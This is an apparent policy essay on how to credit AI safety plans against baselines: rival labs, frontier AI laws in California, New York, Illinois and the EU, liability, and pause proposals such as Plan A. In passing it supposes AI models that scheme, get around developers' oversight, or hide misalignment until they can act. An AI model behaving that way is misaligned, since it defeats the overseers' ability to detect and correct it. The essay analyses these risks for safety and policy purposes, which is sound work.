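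Replaceability also gives a leading company no reason to hurry while it is ahead. A company with a six-month lead, within the range assumed in the *AI 2040* roadmap, could use much of that time for safety work before anyone overtook it. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads rests on this reasoning. Developers have shown that they can accept at least short delays even in a close race. Amodei disclosed in November 2026 that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models in September and then held back a finished model that fell short of the company's safety bar.

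The decision is hard when the company has lost its lead and must either let a rival overtake it or build a model it considers too dangerous. Continuing might be right if the rival is much more reckless, because a careful company that gets there first could use its model to develop defences and better safety methods. But if the company's own model would also be a serious danger, it might be right to let the rival pass, and the rival may even slow down once it no longer feels anyone close behind.

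Suppose that the careful company's model carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 25%. If finishing first would stop the rival's model from being dangerous, the careful company should race, since this lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. But if the rival would build its model anyway and the risks are independent, racing raises the combined risk to 40%. The rival's carelessness therefore doesn't justify racing unless the company has good reason to think that winning would make the rival less dangerous.

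## Comparing a plan with what the law requires

When a law requires every large AI developer to take certain safety measures, a company doesn't fall behind its rivals by taking them. The law also reduces how much credit a voluntary plan deserves. If a plan recommends that a company publish a safety framework, and California already fines large developers that don't have one, the company would probably have published one anyway. On this view, a plan deserves credit only for what goes beyond a developer's legal duties.

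Anyone can check this baseline because statutes are public. Outsiders can only guess what a company would do voluntarily, and the company has reasons to make itself look good. Comparing a plan with the law also stops developers from taking credit for measures they are already required to take. And a company can't withdraw from a statute when competition gets tougher, as Anthropic withdrew from its commitment to pause.

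### Existing law in the no-action baseline

The American counterpart to Britain's Green Book is Circular A-4, in which the White House budget office explains how federal agencies should analyse new regulations. Its no-action baseline includes the rules already in force, so an agency has to consider the effects of other regulations and how well companies obey them. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version, which defines the baseline the same way.

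An AI safety plan that asks for nothing beyond the law can still deserve credit for making compliance more likely. Suppose the law requires a developer to report serious incidents, but there is only an 80% chance that it would do so properly (the figures here are invented). If a plan persuaded the developer to hire people for the job, and this raised the chance to 95%, the plan would deserve credit for the extra 15 percentage points.

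Crediting a plan with everything that exceeds the law would also be a mistake, because developers do some things that no statute requires. A forecast of the world without the plan should therefore include both what the company would choose to do and what the law would actually make it do.

### What the laws demand

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its central duty requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights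 and how it manages the risk that models it uses internally will get around its oversight.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

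Most of the other duties also concern information. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

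Under the definition of an incident, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. This leaves a gap, because a thief could hold a stolen model for a long time before anyone got hurt, and Hobbhahn thinks keeping the weights safe is one of the two things a developer must achieve to avoid catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments aligning the two laws in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate has some stricter terms. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial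 Services and pay a share of the cost of running the law. The department can write further rules.

Illinois passed a third law in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure from developers that put a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the European market, wherever they are based. They must test the model (including by simulating attacks on it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

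Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter write a framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, although they set the criteria themselves. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

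| Law | Who it covers | Largest fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with the main duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
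| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the fines from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The American fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the European law and $1 million for a violation in California.

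Any record of enforcement must be short. New York and Illinois can't penalise anyone under their laws before January 2027, and the European Commission has only had the power to fine these developers since August. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. The public has had little official information about how well developers comply there, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised official summary isn't due until 2027.

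### Whether the federal government could remove the state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but as of early December 2026 no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other ways the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, minimally burdensome national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under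 which federal regulation would override some state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws.

States may weaken their AI laws without losing in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which wasn't specifically about frontier models, with a weaker one in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, but no court had ruled.

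The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would limit the state laws and also replace them with federal rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that version's pre-emption clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would undergo annual audits. Licensed outside bodies would continuously assess the very largest developers and judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

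Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January. The bill will lapse with the old Congress unless members pass it first, so they will probably have to reintroduce it.

The same plan could therefore earn more or less credit next year. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws without replacing them, a plan that recommended publishing a framework might make a difference again. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, even a recommendation to hire outside assessors would add little at the largest companies. Circular A-4 advises agencies to consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice makes a large difference. Following that advice, a plan meant to last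 several years would get one score under present law and others under the most likely changes.

### What the law leaves to choice

A large developer doing business in California must now publish a safety framework, so the baseline for judging its plan is the framework it would write to satisfy the state. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. A company that cites the existence of its framework as evidence of unusual responsibility is therefore taking credit for something the law requires.

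No law requires outside researchers such as Hobbhahn to write a plan, and the measures in Hobbhahn's plan are mostly more specific than the legal duties. The table compares the main measures with the California and New York laws.

| Measure in Hobbhahn's plan | What the state laws require | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Describe security practices and follow them | How strong the protection is |
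| Test for dangerous capabilities | Set thresholds, assess models against them and publish summaries | Which tests to run and which results should stop a release |
| Monitor models' reasoning and actions | Describe how to manage the risk that internal models get around oversight | Whether to monitor, and how closely |
| Prepare safeguards that hold against a scheming model | Describe safeguards against catastrophic risk and apply them | Whether to assume that the model is scheming |
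| Keep models' reasoning readable | Nothing specific | The whole measure |
| Study how scheming arises | Nothing specific | The whole measure |
| Give the security team early access to new models | Nothing specific | The whole measure |
| Be open about safety reasoning | Publish a framework and a report on each model | How much of the argument to publish |

The state laws mostly regulate how developers describe their safety work and leave its quality up to them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledges in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards, and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The European duties to reduce risk and protect the model are more substantial, but they don't specify how closely a company should watch its models or how readable the models' reasoning should be.

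The duty to describe can still change what a company does. A developer that has to explain every year how it deals with models that get around its oversight may be embarrassed to have no measures to report. The law therefore probably makes a large developer more likely to do some monitoring, but leaves a plan plenty of room to improve that monitoring.

Measures that look voluntary may overlap with legal duties. GovAI points out that Anthropic's Risk Reports seem to contain roughly what companies must tell California about catastrophic risk each quarter, and what the European Code calls for in the reports it covers. If so, much of what Anthropic adds is making the information public. This is useful because outside researchers can't criticise a confidential summary, but it adds less than doing the whole assessment would.

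### Laws that grew out of earlier plans

Scoring old plans against current law can be unfair because some of those plans helped to produce the law. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI, which calls these documents a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The California legislature's findings support this, stating that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. New York's legislature adopted almost the same wording.

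A safety framework from 2023 gets no credit for being public when compared with the law of 2026, partly because early frameworks influenced that law. Circular A-4 addresses a related problem. When a regulation mostly restates what a statute already requires, the agency should measure the regulation's effects against the world before the statute. Otherwise, the regulation would seem to have little or no effect. Similarly, an early safety framework should be compared with conditions when it was written, while a plan published now should be compared with current law.

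However, the early frameworks weren't the only reason for the laws. California had already come close to regulating frontier developers by another route. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the governor convened a group of experts after vetoing a broader bill, and lawmakers wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. Some law might well have passed without the voluntary frameworks, although it would probably have looked different.

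New plans could influence the law in the same way. Developers in California and New York must explain how they incorporate the industry's consensus on best practice into their frameworks. If several companies adopted close monitoring of internal models, it could become part of that consensus, and a company that didn't do it would find that explanation harder to give. This pressure is weak, but it would reach companies that had never read the new plans.

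### A reason to promise less

Because developers must comply with frameworks they write themselves, the law may encourage them to write less demanding ones. One company might promise to give outside experts two weeks to test every model before release, while another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model after three days of testing, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine, even though the second may be no safer.

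Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, as GovAI notes, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Separate documents let a company describe ambitious goals without making each one a legal obligation. This can be useful, since a company that risked a fine for every missed goal might stop publishing goals. But readers then have to know which promises the state can enforce.

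The law still partly covers the voluntary document. California bans frontier developers from making false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not the statements appear in their official frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company can therefore miss a goal it set without violating the ban, but it risks violating it by claiming to have met that goal.

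Some other provisions discourage thin frameworks. A California developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a promise. New York's law calls for detail, and the state can write rules to require it. Audits are a less certain remedy, because an auditor who checks only whether a company kept its promises will find fewer faults with a company that made few. Minimum content requirements, like those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would address thin frameworks more directly.

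It's unclear how strong the incentive is. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have this duty, so a developer may worry more about a public lawsuit by the Attorney General than about the money. But the incentive gives plan writers a reason to care whether a measure goes into a developer's legal framework or a blog post. A developer has to carry out a specific measure in its framework or publicly justify removing it, while it can abandon the same measure in a blog post much more easily.

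### Lawsuits under ordinary law

Developers also face claims under laws that aren't specific to frontier models. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safeguards. Other families have brought similar suits. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and announced better safeguards for users in distress.

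The baseline should include the prospect of more suits like these, whether or not these succeed. That prospect gives developers a reason to test their products, keep records and be careful about what they advertise. This is one of the ordinary motives for safety work that Karnofsky had in mind. A plan for companies to protect young users from a chatbot should get less credit because the companies' lawyers would advise that anyway.

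Liability does much less to prevent the dangers that minimal plans mainly address. The suits against OpenAI concern harm to identifiable people from a product on sale. A model that schemes inside a company might injure nobody until it was too late to sue. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the fear of damages will not make it careful enough about a disaster that would cost many times its value.

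The frontier laws leave this part of the baseline mostly unchanged. New York's law gives injured people no new right to sue, but it preserves their rights under other laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also leave generally applicable laws in place.

A published plan might affect a lawsuit against a company that ignored it. Negligence cases depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. If respected researchers had publicly recommended a cheap precaution that would have prevented the injury, the victim's lawyers could cite the recommendation to argue that the company did not take reasonable care. It is uncertain how much this would help, but a plan could matter in this way even if no developer adopted it.

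### Work that could change the law

Anyone who treats the law as fixed will overlook measures that could change it. Akash objected to Hobbhahn's plan on these grounds and wanted Hobbhahn to label it as a plan for a world in which governments stay out and the main tools available are technical. He then suggested the opposite exercise of assuming that technical tools will not be enough and focusing on getting the American government to oversee AGI development much more closely, restrain the race and greatly improve security.

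He had other reasons to doubt that the government would do nothing. A new administration was about to take office, and nobody knew whether AI would cause serious incidents or how convincing demonstrations of its dangers would be. He also pointed out that governments can change course quickly once they see a threat to national security, as the United States did when it passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

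Events since January 2025 have partly supported both men. Hobbhahn's forecast of a few new obligations but no large American law has been fairly accurate so far, since the state laws mostly turn voluntary commitments into duties and Congress has still not passed a statute on frontier safety. But in June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. IAPP's *A View from DC* described this as a shift towards overseeing the most powerful models. A month later, members of both parties sponsored a bill that would allow a cabinet secretary to stop a company from developing such a model.

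Under a fixed legal baseline, people who helped bring about such changes would get no credit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a law like the FRONTIER Act would remove two percentage points of risk, and that a year spent briefing officials and drafting proposals raises its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The work is then worth 0.2 points, twice what the plan in the earlier example earned for recommending a monitor that the company would probably have built anyway.

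Hobbhahn could fairly reply that the company in his thought experiment asked what it should do, and a company can't pass a law. But it can give officials better evidence for deciding whether to pass one. It could report every theft of model weights, including those that haven't yet hurt anyone, and send the state its full assessments of internal risk when the law requires only summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services can already pass reports of critical incidents to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. No current American law requires this extra reporting, which would burden a developer much less than delaying a model.

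## Comparing a plan with a pause

Under every baseline so far, companies continue to build more capable AI. People who think the companies should stop compare a plan with a pause instead, and almost any short list of safeguards does badly in that comparison. They have a strong argument. Suppose a plan leaves a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and a pause would leave a one-in-ten chance. A company that adopts the plan and keeps building is still taking an enormous risk with other people's lives, even if it would have behaved worse without the plan.

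### Three kinds of pause

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops training more capable models while the others continue. A minimal plan can reduce risk more than this. In the earlier example of five developers, a plan that halves the risk at all five removes more than twice as much risk as a pause by one. The pause achieves even less if, as Anthropic argues, the least careful developers then set the pace. But if only one developer adopts the plan, it removes half as much risk as that developer's pause would.

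In a coordinated pause, all the relevant developers stop or slow down together under an enforced agreement or law. Nobody loses ground by complying, which removes the usual objection to pausing alone. A long enforced halt goes further, because governments would maintain it for decades if necessary and would probably restrict advanced chips and some research as well as the training of new models. A minimal plan compares poorly with either of these if they work, and the debate is mostly about whether they would work and whether anyone will agree to them.

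### The case for being able to stop

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, described four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "off switch" and use it to halt dangerous development. In the second, the United States runs a national project to reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else. In the third, called "light touch", governments mostly leave companies alone, much as they do today. In the fourth, rival states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

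An "off switch" here means the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development everywhere. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are, be able to check what people use them for, and have the authority to shut down a training run. Building the switch and using it are separate decisions. Someone who doesn't think AI is dangerous enough to halt today could still want governments to be able to halt it quickly, which they can't do at present.

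The MIRI researchers consider a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction, and they think the other three scenarios carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A national project could lose control of its AI, provoke a war or leave a few people with permanent power. The light-touch world has the same control problem and also lets dangerous abilities spread to terrorists. Mutual sabotage is unstable because nobody knows exactly how far a rival can go before provoking an attack.

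Hobbhahn wrote his plan for the light-touch world, since he assumed no major treaty and no large American law. On the MIRI view, a company that carried out every measure on his list would be doing useful work, but in a scenario that humanity needs to leave. This judgement depends on how likely catastrophe is by default. Holding out for a halt makes sense if we are at the flat bottom of Karnofsky's curve, but if we are nearer the middle, Hobbhahn's measures are worth a great deal while people argue about a halt.

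### Plan A

The main proposal in *AI 2040* is a verified deal between the United States and China. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, calls the deal Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's leaders, gave its four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published:

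- Governments buy time by banning "intelligence explosions", in which AIs very rapidly develop better AIs.
- Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check their work.
- Access to powerful AI spreads, so that no company or country ends up with a monopoly.
- Progress stays reversible. If the deal collapsed, countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, because a new race would otherwise start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

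The deal has to work even if both governments try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how it might. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments could jointly control where new ones go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' heavy electricity use, then move them to licensed sites that both sides could audit. The project estimates this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare, and according to Rodriguez and Cox it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

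Private companies would still train AI under the deal, but with a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. The countries would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of the best human experts. They would then use enormous numbers of these AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to align smarter ones. If that failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Life would still change quickly during the pause, since the scenario has the economy growing by up to 100% a year.

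*Plan A* doesn't propose a complete halt, on the grounds that one probably wouldn't last. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". During a halt, chips and algorithms would also keep improving, making cheating easier, and a hidden project would have longer to catch up. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz's review of the scenario, one of the scenario's authors estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. On these estimates, the deal is much more likely to fail through ordinary politics than through a covert project.

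Some people who want a halt think Plan A allows far too much. One commenter on the review argued that nobody could keep control of millions of AIs as able as the best human minds, however closely governments watched them. Another reader worried that someone would discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, outside any data centre that inspectors could check. Plan A restricts research on algorithms, but it also requires companies to publish what they find, which would help such a discovery spread. The authors accept that reasonable people might prefer the stricter option. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them wrote that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

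*AI 2040* is more critical of simply carrying on. A guide to the scenario by the Japanese company Timewell lists the alternatives it describes: Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects, Plan C is to spend some of America's lead on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is an indefinite halt. *AI 2040* considers the risk of takeover under Plan D unacceptably high. Plan C is closer to a minimal plan, and it is the situation the scenario's alignment roadmap was written for. *AI 2040* judges a plan that lets development continue to be much worse than a deal but much better than what the company would otherwise do.

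According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo also intends Plan A as a "floor". When a politician proposes an AI policy, he wants people to ask where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Hobbhahn's list would fail this test because it stops at the first AI that greatly speeds up research, but this is a strange test for advice to a company, which can't sign a treaty with China. The floor is also low, since Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

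### People who would pause if they could

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause. He meant a global pause, backed by regulation, on new hardware and algorithms as well as larger models. He was much less sure about partial pauses, such as one that applies to only some developers.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction in the same month. He thought that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, including limits on making some computer hardware, would reduce the risk significantly if the world united behind it. He thought the effects of pausing large training runs only in Western countries were less clear. Chip production would continue, so developers would have more hardware when the pause ended and could catch up quickly. Some development might also move to countries with looser rules.

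Both men were defending safety frameworks at the time, but their distinction is a fair reason not to compare a real plan with an ideal pause. If we assume that half the industry would adopt a plan badly, we should assume that half would observe a pause badly too. However, their doubts don't apply equally to every proposal. Plan A covers both leading countries, controls the supply of chips and provides for destroying the new hardware if the deal collapses. Someone who shares Christiano's worries could consistently reject a six-month pause in California and support Plan A.

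### Krier's criticism

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that Plan A would be desirable even if governments agreed to it. The AI Futures Project quotes his nine objections and replies to each in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

Krier thinks societies handle new technology best by trial and error, and that a comprehensive plan leaves too little room for this. He makes an exception for a few risks, such as biological weapons. He argues that people have learned about AI by building it, and would know much less if they had paused at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He also fears that a government able to tap data-centre networks and shut down 90% of the computing power used for training could abuse those powers. He thinks the plan's inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal, not governments that oppress people. He finds the politics naive, particularly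 the idea that China would agree.

Plan A's proponents reply that it allows ten years of trial and error, while the alternatives allow a few months. They would keep scaling up to roughly the most capable AI that people can still control, rather than stop at a primitive model. On state power, they say an American president can already do great damage to an AI company through export controls or emergency production laws, and that publishing research would let the public see more of what governments and companies are doing. They think China would agree to the plan because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie.

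The authors make the better case about GPT-2, but their case on state power is weaker. As one commenter pointed out, a president who tried to use existing powers to supervise AI closely would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court, whereas Plan A would make such supervision permanent and routine. Several readers also complained that the response treats ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations.

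The two sides use different baselines. The authors say that Krier is in practice advocating Plan D, a race that ends in disaster. Krier expects no sudden, uncontrollable leap, and he points out that much of Plan A's safety machinery, including outside audits and the monitoring of models' reasoning, is already being developed. If he is right, ordinary adaptation will prevent much of the harm, so a slowdown would have large downsides and add little protection. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He also warns that a capable, misaligned AI could hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. If this is a realistic danger, Krier's preferred method of trial and error would fail when it matters most, because people can't learn from errors they don't see.

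### How likely is a pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months, and none did. In September 2026 some of the developers began asking for something similar. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, and his announcement went viral (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Three days later, within about nine hours, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

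Slowing AI progress differs greatly from pausing it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though he still expects it to be rapid. Amodei's proposals begin with giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, which a minimal plan could easily include. He also wants democracies to coordinate with each other and then with authoritarian governments, though he concedes that China's cooperation would be hard to get. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown.

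President Trump reacted by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Two weeks later he and President Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would count. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

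The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these agreements limits how capable a model either country may train. Plan A would also need the two governments to manage the chip supply together, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

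A deal on the scale of Plan A therefore looks very unlikely while Trump is president. This counts less against the plan than it seems to, because its authors don't expect a deal before 2029, after an election that they think AI will dominate. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies, which wouldn't need China's agreement, and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who rely heavily on American advances.

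Public opinion is more favourable to a pause than official policy is. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits, and agreeing with them in a survey is easier than accepting their drawbacks. Still, a politician who proposed a pause would not clearly be going against voters.

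The odds of a deal matter little to a plan's score when the baseline is a forecast. Suppose that default practice leaves a 50% risk of catastrophe, a minimal plan lowers it to 40%, and a deal would lower it to 15%. (The 15% is Kokotajlo's figure, and the other two are invented.) Compared with a guaranteed deal, the plan is 25 points worse. Now suppose the chance of a deal is only 10%. Assume also that the plan does not affect that chance, which is a separate dispute. The plan then removes ten points of risk in the nine cases out of ten where no deal happens, so it is worth nine points. If the chance of a deal is 20%, the plan is still worth eight points.

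### A risk nobody should accept

The low odds of a pause do not make it acceptable for developers to carry on. When Axios interviewed Kokotajlo for *First look*, he said it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen. On this view, a pause is a standard for judging developers, even if no one expects them to meet it.

Shlegeris has judged one of his own plans by such a standard. In 2023 he described how a developer might try to align its AI, and he thought the plan would leave a 10–20% risk of takeover. He later called that level of risk objectively unacceptable. A plan can be unacceptably risky and still be the best one that a hurried company is likely to follow. But a reader who saw only the plan might have thought that safety researchers were willing to accept the risk.

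In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, judged Anthropic by an absolute standard. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the centre organised, says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". In *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), Constantin reports that the centre cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

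More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week, including Nobel laureates, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Verdon and MIRI's president can't both be measuring Anthropic against a pause, so the signatures show wide distrust of the company but not agreement on what it should do instead. The statement's complaint is that Anthropic alone presents itself as the safe company. It describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, and doesn't say that Anthropic is more dangerous than they are. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best safety grade of any company last summer, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement. These are consistent, because the best company in an industry can still fall far below an acceptable standard.

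Anthropic had already answered the charge about its pledges by arguing against stopping alone. That argument uses what Anthropic's rivals would do as the baseline for judging the company, while the statement uses what Anthropic itself says the danger requires.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long disputed whether people may take their own future failings into account when deciding what they ought to do. The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will write a decent review on time.

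Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that the professor ought to decline because he would not actually write the review if he accepted. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting and then writing the review is the best thing he can do. Both views have awkward consequences. Under possibilism, he ought to take a step that will lead to the worst outcome, in which there is no review at all. Under actualism, his own laziness excuses him from accepting, so a lazier professor seems to have fewer duties.

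Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism doesn't fully excuse the professor. They hold that he ought not to accept, given that he won't write the review, but that he ought to accept and write it. He is therefore right to decline the editor's request, but he still fails to do everything he should.

A developer might reason like the professor: "It would be best if we stopped. We aren't going to stop, so we ought to build the model with good monitoring." An actualist can agree about the monitoring, but on Jackson and Pargetter's view the developer also ought to stop, and the monitoring doesn't make up for its failure to stop. A possibilist rejects the developer's excuse, but would have to admit that telling this developer to plan for a pause could backfire. If it cut its work on safeguards because it expected to stop, and then didn't, it would be like the professor who accepted and wrote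 nothing.

This dispute concerns only the developer's own failings. Actualists and possibilists can both take other people's behaviour as given where the agent can't change it. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals therefore differs from the professor's excuse, although it may fail for other reasons. A developer makes the professor's excuse when it says that its own managers would never tolerate a delay, or that it would break a promise to pause as soon as keeping it became expensive.

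By contrast, a friend who knows the professor's habits can advise him to decline without approving of those habits. Hobbhahn can likewise assume that his imaginary company won't accept more than three months' delay, because he has no power to make it wait longer. He is forecasting what someone else will do, whereas a chief executive who says "we won't stop" is stating a decision that he or she could change. So an adviser can plan around a developer's negligence, but the developer can't cite that plan as proof that the negligence is acceptable.

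The distinction also applies inside a company, where people control different things. Shlegeris's ten employees can treat their managers' carelessness as given, but the managers can't. The board has even less excuse to do so, since it could replace the managers.

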